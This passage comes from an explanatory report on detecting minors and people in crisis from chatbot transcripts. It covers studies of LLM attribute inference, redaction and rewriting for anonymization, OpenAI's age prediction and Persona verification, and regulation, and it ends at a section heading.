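Some clues reveal a writer's age through simple arithmetic. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who was nine "when the first iPhone was released". The iPhone came out in 2007, so the writer was born around 1998. Software that deletes only the writer's current age therefore doesn't hide how old they are.

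Most clues suggest a stage of life rather than an exact age. A school timetable, a curfew, a parent who confiscates the phone or a university entrance exam suggests a minor, while a night shift or a tenancy agreement suggests an adult. Each clue is weak on its own, since teachers have timetables too and plenty of adults live with their parents. They become useful when several in the same conversation point to the same stage.

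A reader also has to work out whom each clue describes. Suppose Maya's foster mother had typed, "Tess Moran posted the photos again, and my girl has an exam on Monday." The message would still mention the classmate, the photos and the exam, but the writer would be an adult. Adults also reminisce about school, paste in other people's messages and write stories about teenagers. The chatbot's replies can also mislead if it guessed earlier that the user was at school and a reader takes the guess for a fact.

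Redaction can make age harder to judge. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) used a commercial tool set to remove names, ages, dates and numbers from Reddit comments, along with words for people, such as "husband". With that setting, "My daughter's exams start Monday" could become "My * exams start Monday", which sounds like a pupil wrote it.

The redaction tool was best at hiding traits that writers had more or less stated. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing traits such as age, location and income fell from 85% to 44% after redaction on the comments that human labellers found easiest, but only from 78% to 64% on comments where the labellers had to reason their way to the answer. Before redaction, GPT-4 got the age right 78% of the time. That figure overstates how well it would do on users in general, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and scored only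 the traits that a labeller had been fairly sure of, which excluded users who gave nothing away.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used such clues to find posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Reddit forums about AI companions. They told GPT-4o-mini to treat a stated age as strong evidence, references to school, parents and exams as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model found 74.0% of the teenagers' posts with a precision of 95.4%. But the posts still contained any ages their writers had given, and nobody verified who the writers were. The result shows that a model can recognise posts that look like a teenager's, but not how many teenagers write such posts.

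### A test without stated ages

In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can recognise a minor who never gives an age. They generated 8,328 dialogues in Chinese. About half were based on anonymised requests for psychological help, and the rest on topics from 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or exams. They deliberately made the adults hard to tell from minors by including university students, people studying for professional exams and young adults with problems that a teenager might have.

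The training and tuning dialogues contained explicit statements of age or life stage, but the 1,665 test dialogues, from 833 minors and 832 adults, contained none.

Zhang and colleagues built their detector around Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Before it decides, the model has to quote the words it relies on, match each clue to the right person and note any clues that point the other way. It also receives timing information and up to three similar training dialogues for comparison. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, repeatedly proposed changes to the detector's instructions. The system adopted a change only if it improved results on the tuning dialogues without lowering the main score.

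The finished detector found 90.4% of the minors, with a precision of 93.6%. The same Gemini model with one carefully written prompt found almost as many, 88.2%, but its precision was 83.2%. The detector's extra components mainly helped the model avoid mistaking adults for minors. Without the comparison dialogues and timing information, the detector found slightly more minors (92.3%), but its precision dropped to 86.7%.

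Two models that the team trained on labelled dialogues did much worse. Chinese-RoBERTa, a general language model, found 63.6% of the minors, and Aegis-Guard, a safety classifier, found 52.8%. They had probably learned to rely on the explicit statements that the test dialogues lacked. Lothritz and colleagues' models had a similar mismatch between training and use, but in this study the missing sentences were the strongest evidence.

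The team also gave 40 of the test dialogues, weighted towards difficult ones, to 50 adults without special training. On average, these readers were right 72.6% of the time, with 83.4% on the easy dialogues and 54.8%, close to chance, on five borderline ones. Their majority vote was right on 86.8% of the 38 dialogues where they didn't tie. The detector did no better than the average reader on the 40 dialogues. Its three runs scored 60.0%, 77.5% and 65.0%, an average of 67.5%, compared with 92.1% on the full test. Forty dialogues are too few to rank the detector against the readers with confidence, but the drop in its accuracy shows that its high overall score depends on the easier cases.

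The larger limitation is that none of the minors were real. A model wrote their lines, and the label often came from the source material, so a dialogue based on a school textbook counted as a minor's. Real 15-year-olds may never mention school or parents in a conversation. The detector classifies a dialogue with too little evidence as an adult's, so it would miss these users without warning. The test also covered only one language and one country's school system, whose exams and timetables may be easier or harder to recognise than those elsewhere.

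Zhang and colleagues advise against using the result alone to trigger serious automatic action. They want human review of uncertain cases and a way for users to appeal.

### False alarms when most users are adults

Half of the speakers in this test were minors, likely a far larger share than among a general chatbot's users, so the detector's precision would be lower in practice. How much lower depends partly on how often it wrongly flags adults, which can be estimated from the test results. The detector caught about 753 of the 833 minors. Since 93.6% of its alarms were right, it must have raised about 805 in total, including about 52 false ones. It therefore wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the 832 adults.

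Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are minors. This figure is an assumption, chosen only for illustration. Putting it into the precision formula gives

precision = 0.904*0.05 / (0.904*0.05 + 0.062*0.95) ≈ 0.43.

Among a million users, the detector would correctly flag 45,200 minors, miss 4,800 and wrongly flag 58,900 adults, so only about 43% of the users it flagged would be minors.

The same calculation changes how the methods compare:

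| Method | Minors found | Adults wrongly flagged | Precision in the test | Precision if 5% of users are minors (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa, trained on the dialogues | 64% | 31% | 67% | 10% |
| Aegis-Guard, trained on the dialogues | 53% | 6% | 90% | 31% |
| Gemini with one prompt | 88% | 18% | 83% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues' full detector | 90% | 6% | 94% | 43% |

If 5% of users were minors, the single prompt would be half as precise as the full detector, although it seems only somewhat less precise in the test. The full detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.2% to about 0.5% for 90% of its alarms to be correct at that base rate.

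These estimates could be too high or too low. The adults in the test resembled minors by design, while a real user base includes many people asking about mortgages and back pain, who should set off fewer false alarms. But if real minors leave fewer clues than invented ones, both recall and precision would fall.

### Age in real ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella's work is a useful check because its users were real. They analysed the full ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 adults in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also gave their age, gender and country in a survey. Llama 3.3, an open model, first flagged messages in which users described themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two", and the researchers removed these. The same model then guessed who each user was from the remaining messages, which it had not flagged.

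The researchers scored the guesses by F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score with a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age band. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names were also removed from the text, which could affect the country score but should matter much less for age.

A score of 0.51 for age is better than always guessing the commonest band, which would score 0.23. It is barely better than the 0.48 of a conventional classifier that the researchers trained on vocabulary, style and topics. The average also hides large differences between age groups:

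| Age band | Users | Share the model recognised | Share of its guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 69% | 60% |
| 25–34 | 424 | 51% | 53% |
| 35–44 | 185 | 35% | 36% |
| 45 and over | 59 | 0% | 0% |

The model also needed more text to infer age than the other traits. When it settled on the right answer, it typically needed only the first 5% of a user's history for gender or country, but 70% for age. This makes linking a user's conversations more valuable, because someone who sees one conversation at a time never has that much text from one user. Even so, accuracy on age across all users rose only from 43% after the first 5% of the history to 52% after all of it.

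Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations to see why it made mistakes, and found four stereotypes. The model treated technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, and it put users over 45 in younger age bands because they discussed topics such as 3D modelling software.

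A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer, and there may also be a simpler reason. Only 6% of these users were 45 or over, and a model biased towards young ages for ChatGPT users will rarely predict that band. The problem also occurs outside chats. In a smaller Indian group that also donated Google and YouTube histories, the model put none of the 18 users aged 45 or over in that band, whichever source it used.

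Anyone who used such a model to study how chatbots treat older people would find almost none of them in stripped logs. A model that did find some would probably pick those who fit the stereotype, such as people who ask about pensions or struggle with a printer, and so misrepresent the group. Stated ages are most useful for people whose writing doesn't match their age, and Safe Harbor would allow ages up to 89 to stay in the logs.

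The finding doesn't prove that models fail to recognize very old users. With 59 users, a score of zero is compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 5%. The top band also groups 46-year-olds with 85-year-olds, and the donors did paid tasks online, so they are likely more comfortable with technology than others their age.

The study also can't show whether a model would recognise a minor, because it included none. The youngest age band was 18–24, so the model would have had to put a 15-year-old there. The model struggled to separate people in their early twenties from people around 30, which is discouraging, but minors may be easier to distinguish because leaving school changes what people write about more than turning 25 does.

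The gap between this study and Zhang and colleagues' has several plausible causes. Choosing between two groups is easier than choosing between four, and invented dialogues contain clues that someone put there deliberately. Both studies used fairly modest models. When Zaman and Garimella compared four open models on 100 age guesses, accuracy rose from 38% with the smallest to 51% with the largest. Newer models will probably infer more from the same text, which would help both a detector and an intruder.

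### Rewriting the text to hide age

If redaction leaves clues to age in the text, a company that wants to hide age has to change the wording. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compared redaction with rewording on synthetic online comments whose supposed writers had known traits. A strong language model inferred the writer's age correctly 76% of the time from the original comments and 80% of the time after redaction with Microsoft's Azure tool, a rise presumably due to chance. On a harder set, where the clues were in the context rather than in explicit identifiers, accuracy was 91% before redaction and 87% after.

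Rewriting comments hid the writers' traits better than redaction did. Staab and colleagues devised a method in which one language model guesses the writer's traits and explains its guesses, and another edits the passages that gave the traits away. The two then repeat the process. On real comments from 426 Reddit users, the accuracy of guesses across eight traits fell from 87% to 66% after ordinary redaction and to 42% after five rounds of rewriting.

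Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained one small model to do both jobs. During training they penalised every confident guess that remained possible, right or wrong. When they penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger model could still detect them. At its most private setting, the finished system cut correct guesses about age to 30% on the main set and 53% on the harder one.

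The most private rewrites lost much of the original meaning. A language model rated how much survived on a scale from 0 to 1, and these rewrites scored 0.42 on the main set and 0.36 on the harder one, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 for redaction. They were still easy to read, so an analyst could read them without suspecting how much was missing. Hiding age alone should remove less meaning, because this system targeted eight traits at once, including occupation and income.

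Milder rewriting can preserve more of a text's meaning than redaction. Staab and colleagues asked 50 people to compare samples with the originals. These raters scored the preservation of meaning at 0.73 after up to three rounds of rewriting and 0.47 after redaction, which had left many asterisks in short comments.

Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, found that methods that gave more protection kept much less of the original wording. In tests on the same kind of synthetic comments, their own method kept 94% of the wording but stopped the attacking model from inferring the trait in only 23% of cases. Staab and colleagues' method, running on GPT-5, kept 58% and stopped it in 64% of cases. A method that adds random noise to the choice of words kept 1% and stopped it in 95%. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good rewrite may use different words, but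 a text that shares only 1% of its wording with the original is no use for spotting vulnerable users.

When the goal is to find minors, a careless rewrite can create false alarms as well as hide true cases. In one of their examples, a comment about saving money mentions busy "uni days", which reveals the writer's university education. One model changed this to "weekdays", which hid the trait. Another changed it to "school days", which failed to hide the education and could make an adult student look like a schoolchild.

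Users can't easily remove clues about themselves from what they write. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults to rewrite short texts so that a language model could no longer infer a particular trait. The participants succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer terms. Participants mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because the clue usually survived in other words. Leaving details out, generalising or adding ambiguity worked better. A teenager who avoids giving her age may therefore still reveal it.

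### The same clues serve both sides

A company that only redacts its transcripts keeps many of the clues that a detector of minors needs, but an advertiser, a data thief or a curious employee could use the same clues. If the company rewrites the text until nobody can infer age, the detector must fail too, as Chen and colleagues' bound implies. Loiseau and colleagues warn that obscuring style and context may remove signals that safety monitoring needs.

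Partial rewriting is a poor compromise because it could leave a company without a usable detector well before it gave users much privacy. An advertiser still gains something from guessing age correctly half the time, but a company that restricts accounts or contacts parents needs to be right more often. If 5% of users were minors, 57% of the alarms from Zhang and colleagues' detector would be false even without rewriting. If rewriting halved the detector's recall and left the number of false alarms unchanged, that share would rise to 72%.

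The risks also differ between teenagers. One who writes about homework and curfews is easy to recognize as a teenager, both for people who want to protect her and for people who want to harm her. One who writes like an adult has more privacy but less protection. A company may be able to recognize her through account signals, such as when she uses the chatbot, but an outside researcher with only the text cannot.

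None of these studies ran a detector for minors on rewritten chats or checked whether signs of distress survived the rewriting. A rewrite meant to hide only age might keep Maya's sleeplessness and her thought that nobody would notice if she was gone, but the low scores for preserving meaning are a reason to test that before relying on it.

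## Predicting age from account behaviour, and the age-assurance debate

A teenager who writes like an adult may still use a chatbot at the times a teenager would, stopping during lessons and returning at four in the afternoon. The company can see this pattern because it has the account data as well as the text. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, such as asking for a birth date, predicting age from behaviour, or checking a face or passport. OpenAI uses all three for ChatGPT.

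### How ChatGPT sorts its accounts

OpenAI first asks for the user's age at sign-up. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version is a set of filters, settings and instructions that OpenAI switches on for an account, not a separate app.

The second step deals with people who give an adult's age, as Maya did when she entered a birth year that made her 19. A prediction model estimates whether the account holder is under 18. When the rollout began in January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI gives no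 weights for these signals in either document.

If the model classifies an account as probably belonging to a minor, the account stays open but moves to the teen version, and the owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. ChatGPT then reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also stops showing ads.

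An adult who is wrongly given the teen protections can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover the document number. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Most users can ignore the prompt and keep the teen protections, but some get a separate notice that requires a check by a deadline.

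OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. An adult who dislikes having their habits analysed can therefore replace continuous prediction with a single check of their face or ID. But OpenAI offers verification only on some accounts, and the button doesn't appear in the age settings of accounts it already classes as adult. Users with those accounts can write to the company to object.

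The model can also later reclassify a teenager as an adult, which moves the account out of the teen version. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains to families that only the account holder can verify their age. A parent who notices the mistake therefore can't correct it and has to persuade the teenager to give up the adult version.

### Signals that disappear with the account

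Most of these signals come from the account rather than the words, so an analyst who receives stripped transcripts loses many of them. The number lost depends on whether a code still links each user's conversations.

| Signal | One unlinked transcript | Transcripts linked by a code, with times kept |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | This conversation only | The whole history |
| Time of day | One reading, if the timestamp stays | The daily pattern |
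| Use over time | Lost | Kept |
| Age of the account | Lost | A minimum, from the earliest transcript |
| Age stated at sign-up | Lost | Lost, unless someone copies it across |
| Result of a Persona check | Lost | Lost, unless someone copies it across |

Even the signals that survive can mislead. A timestamp of 16:00 suggests the end of the school day only if the analyst knows the time zone, and thorough de-identification may have removed the location. Date-shifting by 40 days turns Mondays into Saturdays, so a pupil who is silent during lessons seems to be silent at weekends. A shift of 42 days would preserve the weekdays but could still move term time into the holidays.

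A company can avoid much of this by predicting users' ages before it separates the transcripts from the accounts, then attaching the predictions to the transcripts. Some predictions will be wrong, and researchers will not have the account data to check them.

People can use ChatGPT without logging in, and a logged-out chat has no stated age, account age or history. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI might be missing users at an unknown rate, including teenagers who are logged out or give a false age.

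### Errors in both directions

OpenAI gives no error rate in its January announcement, its August launch post or its November help page. The best available figure comes from a leak. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that the system at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The 12% figure dates from development, and the current rate could be higher or lower.

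Age prediction also misclassifies some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. Complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since adults whom the system classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

The missing number matters a great deal, because most users are adults. Suppose that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, that 100 million of them are minors, and that half of those minors gave their true age at sign-up. Prediction then has to find the other 50 million among 950 million accounts. If it misses 12% of them, it finds 44 million. The rest depends on how often it wrongly flags an adult:

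| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults moved to the teen version | Share of moved accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 83% |
| 5% | 45 million | 49% |
| 10% | 90 million | 33% |

These figures are illustrative, and the half is a guess. They probably overstate how well the system works, because teenagers who lie about their age may also be harder to spot than those who don't.

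A company can shift errors from one group to the other by choosing how sure the model must be before it acts. Let P be the model's probability that a user is a minor, M the harm of leaving a minor in the adult version, and A the harm of restricting an adult. Leaving the account alone has an expected harm of P × M, and moving it has an expected harm of (1 − P) × A. Moving the account is the better choice when

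P > A / (A + M).

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict every account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. OpenAI's stated policy leans this way, since the company defaults to the safer version when it is unsure or has incomplete information.

The right threshold depends on what happens to the people the model flags. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version loses access to some content and can appeal. Australia's minimum-age law, in force since December 2025, bars under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, so someone wrongly flagged as under 16 loses their account. Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts under that law, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to assign users to ChatGPT's teen version but too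 crude to enforce Australia's ban.

### Accounts registered at 19

The most detailed outside test used accounts much like Maya's. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for children, has a research arm called the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its staff registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). They brought up puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also said they were 13 and in middle school.

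None of the accounts moved to the teen version. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, yet the filters stayed off and nobody asked for verification.

Seven days of testing on a few accounts can't produce an error rate, because each account counts once no matter how many prompts it sends. But the result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate for users like these, since a system with that rate would miss three unrelated accounts in a row only about once in 580 tries.

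These accounts may have been unusually hard to classify. They were new, so two of the listed signals, account age and use over time, were of little help. The testers were active during school hours, when a real 13-year-old is usually in class, and the number of prompts they sent may have looked more typical of an adult at work. A week may also have been too short for OpenAI to update its predictions. These explanations are still hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to the safer version when information is incomplete, because a week-old account provides very little information.

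The most likely explanation is that the prediction model relies on general topics and habits, and gives little or no weight to a user explicitly stating their age in a chat. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If so, the company had the most useful evidence and didn't use it. A stranger with a redacted transcript and no account data would have estimated the user's age better, provided the redaction left "I'm 13" in place.

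The test has a possible conflict of interest. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, although the institute says it keeps full control over its results. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors before publication.

Correctly identifying a teenager helps only as much as the teen version does. In the same assessment, the teen version consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay, but the crisis replies were mixed. Testers used accounts registered as 13-year-olds to send 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource, both before and after the August launch. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that brought in a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed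 between the two rounds, so the new settings aren't necessarily the cause. Both rounds used teen accounts, so they don't show how much worse an undetected teenager fares in the adult version.

### What other companies have done

Other companies rely on different evidence, which survives de-identification to varying degrees. At the end of 2025, Anthropic allowed only adults to use its chatbot, Claude. Users confirmed at sign-up that they were 18 or over, software flagged conversations in which someone claimed to be younger, and the company closed accounts that a review confirmed belonged to minors. It was also developing a detector for subtler signs of age. A redacted transcript can preserve an explicit statement of age, which is the signal ChatGPT seems to have missed in the institute's test, but this signal can't identify minors who don't mention their age.

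Google used the signals furthest removed from chat text. In 2025 it began estimating the ages of American account holders from their activity elsewhere in its services, such as their searches and the kinds of videos they watched on YouTube. An analyst with only chat transcripts would have none of these signals, whether or not the transcripts were redacted.

Character.AI, which offers chats with invented characters, stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations in November 2025. It built its own age-prediction model and used Persona to check the ages of people who disputed the result. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, including users who claimed to be adults but whom its prediction system classified as teenagers. At both companies, an adult misclassified as a teenager lost a whole feature. That is a heavier penalty than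 ChatGPT's filters and gives the user a stronger reason to hand over an ID.

### What regulators ask for

European privacy regulators worry first about what an age check reveals. In its February 2025 statement on age assurance, the EDPB asked for methods proportionate to the risk and held that they should not give companies extra means to identify, locate, profile or track people. Predicting age from behaviour fits this guidance awkwardly. It spares most adults a document check, but the GDPR counts automated analysis of a person's behaviour as profiling, and the company profiles every user to find a minority of them. OpenAI can reply that it already holds the data, but this addresses concerns about collection better than concerns about use, since a log of when somebody was awake becomes more revealing once a model draws conclusions from it. OpenAI delayed its European rollout to deal with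 what it called regional requirements.

Britain's two regulators emphasise different things. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Under its children's code, services that children are likely to use can either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk or give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option needs no age data. It works well for privacy settings, but a chatbot that treated every adult as a 13-year-old would be less useful to a nurse asking about overdoses.

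Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, focuses on whether age checks work. Its 2025 guidance calls for "highly effective" age assurance on services that must keep children away from pornography or from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom accepts that matching a face to an ID or estimating age from a face can meet this standard, but ticking a box to confirm one's age cannot. If a company publishes no error rates for its prediction model, outsiders cannot judge the model by the same criteria.

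Australia tested age-assurance technology before its minimum-age law took effect. The government's trial concluded in 2025 that companies could check ages privately and effectively, and that no single method suited every situation. But it also found that some providers kept more data than they needed in case regulators or police later asked for it.

American law gives companies an incentive not to learn which users are minors, because some duties apply only when they know. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a children's privacy law that requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, but the law covers a general-audience service only when it actually knows that the user is a child. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots likewise imposes some duties, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, only for users the operator knows are minors.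 Even so, in September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

States have since taken stronger action. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. A month later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and that it collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. No court has ruled on these claims. They present OpenAI with a conflict, because finding out who is a child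 means collecting or analysing more data about everyone, children included.

### The case for checking and the case against

Child-safety groups argue that protections that start only when a child tells the truth about their age will miss many of those who most want to avoid them. Two-thirds of American 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and ChatGPT is the one they name most often. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT never asked for proof of age, whatever the registered age. The institute adds that a partly working system may be worse than it looks, because a parent who sees ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old will assume that the protections for 13-year-olds are on.

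That argument supports better detection more clearly than it supports universal ID checks. In the institute's own test, the user had stated her age, and acting on that statement would have required no documents or new data.

Privacy groups object that age checks affect everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has long argued that mandatory checks end anonymous use, shut out people without papers and create stores of documents that thieves could target. The risk of theft is real. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor reviewing age appeals may have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Like an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager, those users were disputing a decision about their age. When OpenAI announced its plans, it acknowledged that ID checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered the compromise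 worthwhile, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

Persona's seven-day deletion limits the damage a thief could do, but a steady flow of appeals means there are always some documents to steal. The false-alarm rate is therefore a measure of privacy risk as well as accuracy. If ChatGPT wrongly flagged 5% of adults in the earlier illustration, 45 million people would have to choose between showing their face or documents and staying in the teen version.

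Age checks may also make people less willing to confide in a chatbot. Someone who has just uploaded a passport may hesitate to type that they want to die, even if the chatbot company never sees the passport. This effect is hard to measure because people who keep silent leave no transcript.

Predicting age from account behaviour, with an optional appeal, seems a fair compromise for mild restrictions. The case for it would be much stronger if OpenAI published how often its system classifies adults as minors and minors as adults. Prediction is a weak basis for closing accounts or alerting parents, because each error there does more harm.

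### Passing on an age band

Another approach is to tell the chatbot only the user's age band. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as signed in October 2025, takes this approach from January 2027. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the operating system passes one of four bands to apps that ask: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law doesn't require anyone to show a document. A developer who receives the band is treated as knowing the user's age, so developers have much less incentive to avoid finding out.

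Recording an age band or an adult-or-minor flag instead of a date of birth reveals less about who a user is. A date of birth within an 80-year span is one of about 29,200 possibilities, which is up to 14.8 bits of information. Singling out one user in a billion takes about 30 bits, so a birth date alone can supply about half of them. Four age bands carry at most 2 bits, and an adult-or-minor flag at most 1. ChatGPT may need only the flag at present, because the Youth AI Safety Institute detected no difference in how it treated accounts registered at 13 and at 17.

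OpenAI uses a verified birth date to move users out of the teen version when they turn 18, so it has a reason to want the full date. An age band can also accidentally reveal that date. If the signal changes from "16 to 17" to "adult" on someone's birthday, any app that checks daily can be used to work out when they were born. Updating bands in batches, say once a quarter, would mostly prevent this, but some new adults would have to wait to be classified as adults.

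A self-declared age band is accurate only if the person who set up the device told the truth. Cryptographic credentials are meant to prove age without revealing identity. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a document once and puts a digitally signed record of the birth date on the user's phone. When a chatbot requires proof of age, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the user holds a validly signed record with a birth date at least 18 years ago and reveals nothing else. The chatbot company verifies the proof with the issuer's public key. The phone generates a new proof each time, so a well-designed scheme prevents two services from discovering that they share a customer. The European Commission published a blueprint for an age-verification app in July 2025 and plans to add zero-knowledge proofs to it.

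The mathematics protects the record but can't establish who is typing. A family tablet that a parent set up will send an adult age band even when a child is using it, and a boy who borrows his brother's account also presents his brother's proof of age. Adults without a passport, a recent phone or a settled immigration status may have nothing to present, and other adults may refuse to present anything. A service that treats a missing credential as a sign of youth will class both groups with the children.

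Under California's law, a developer that has clear and convincing information of its own that a user's age differs from the age band in the signal it receives must rely on that information instead. "I'm 15" in a chat might well qualify, especially if the user repeats it. But a company can find such a statement only by examining the text, so the signal reduces the need to analyse conversations but doesn't remove it.

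An age band would be valuable for research on stripped transcripts because it would preserve the user's approximate age after identifying details are removed. If Maya's foster mother had entered the girl's real age when she set up the phone, a transcript marked "13 to 15" would still show that a child wrote it, even if the pipeline deleted her age, class and school. But if Maya were using a phone that an older friend had passed on to her, the transcript would carry an adult's band, and deleting "I'm 15" would remove the only evidence that the band was wrong.

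## People in crisis: what is lost when conversations are no longer linked

A user's age barely changes from month to month, so one clear clue can settle it for every conversation on the account. A crisis, however, can begin, deepen and pass within weeks, so spotting one often requires knowing what the user wrote earlier and how long ago, as well as what the current message says. When a company removes the code that links a user's conversations, it keeps the text of each conversation but loses this history.

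### What a single message can show

Readers can recognize some signs of crisis without seeing a user's earlier conversations. If a user describes a plan to die, that is as clear in an unlinked transcript as in a linked one. Maya's remark that nobody would notice if she was gone is less explicit, but few readers would overlook it.

Other people write in hints or code. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,003 messages, mostly from Singaporean online communities, to test how AI systems respond to indirect language about suicide, self-harm and distress. The ten mental-health specialists who advised the team said that some young people write "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for scars from self-harm. De-identification software should keep these words because they don't identify anyone, but a detector has to be able to interpret them.

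The specialists also stressed asking a follow-up question when one message leaves the situation uncertain. A chatbot can do this during the conversation, but in tests of five AI systems, the replies asked a clarifying question only 60.0% to 82.5% of the time when the scoring guide called for one. They offered support at least 90.5% of the time when the guide called for that. An analyst who reads the transcript later can't ask anything, so the user's other conversations are the nearest substitute for an answer.

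Even professionals read single messages differently. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 messages for what the writer intended, why they were writing and how a good reply would respond. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, the average overlap between pairs was 0.507 for the peer-support workers and 0.545 for the clinicians. Some of this disagreement is about the reply rather than the writer's state of mind. But all six also had an invented description of each writer, which a stripped transcript would not include.

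Tan and colleagues also had language models rewrite many of the original posts as chat messages, search queries or answers to an intake form. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 10% of the rewrites made the distress seem more or less serious than it was. The rewriting was meant to add variety, not protect privacy, but rewriting to hide a user's age could similarly distort how serious their distress seems.

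### Signs that need a history

Unlinking conversations can easily hide a user's past suicide attempt. Suppose the user mentions the attempt in March, and in April asks only for help with a farewell email to colleagues. Read alone, the April conversation looks like it came from somebody changing jobs.

An analyst can see that a user's mood is getting worse only by comparing conversations, unless the user happens to describe the change. A single question about a possible means of self-harm, such as how dangerous a medicine is, could come from a worried parent or a nursing student. It is more worrying when the same person asks four times in ten days, in between questions about sleeplessness.

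To find the past attempt, an analyst only has to know that the March and April conversations came from the same user. To see a decline, the analyst must also know the order of the conversations and the time between them, because four questions in ten days mean something different from four questions in four years. Safe Harbor's year-only dates would therefore remove part of the signal even if the dataset kept its user codes, whereas shifting all of a user's dates by the same amount would preserve it.

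Researchers often use a person's history to assess suicide risk. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) treats risk as constantly changing and predicts the risk level of a user's next post from a series of earlier posts. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot and uses a reviewing model to look for crises that the chatbot's own detector missed. The reviewing model rates only the current session, but it receives summaries of the user's earlier sessions as background.

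Context also matters within a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) contains 13,312 excerpts from Chinese group chats. It includes the messages around each warning sign because the sign alone was often ambiguous. Removing user codes does not harm this kind of context as long as each conversation is kept whole.

### One post or a whole history

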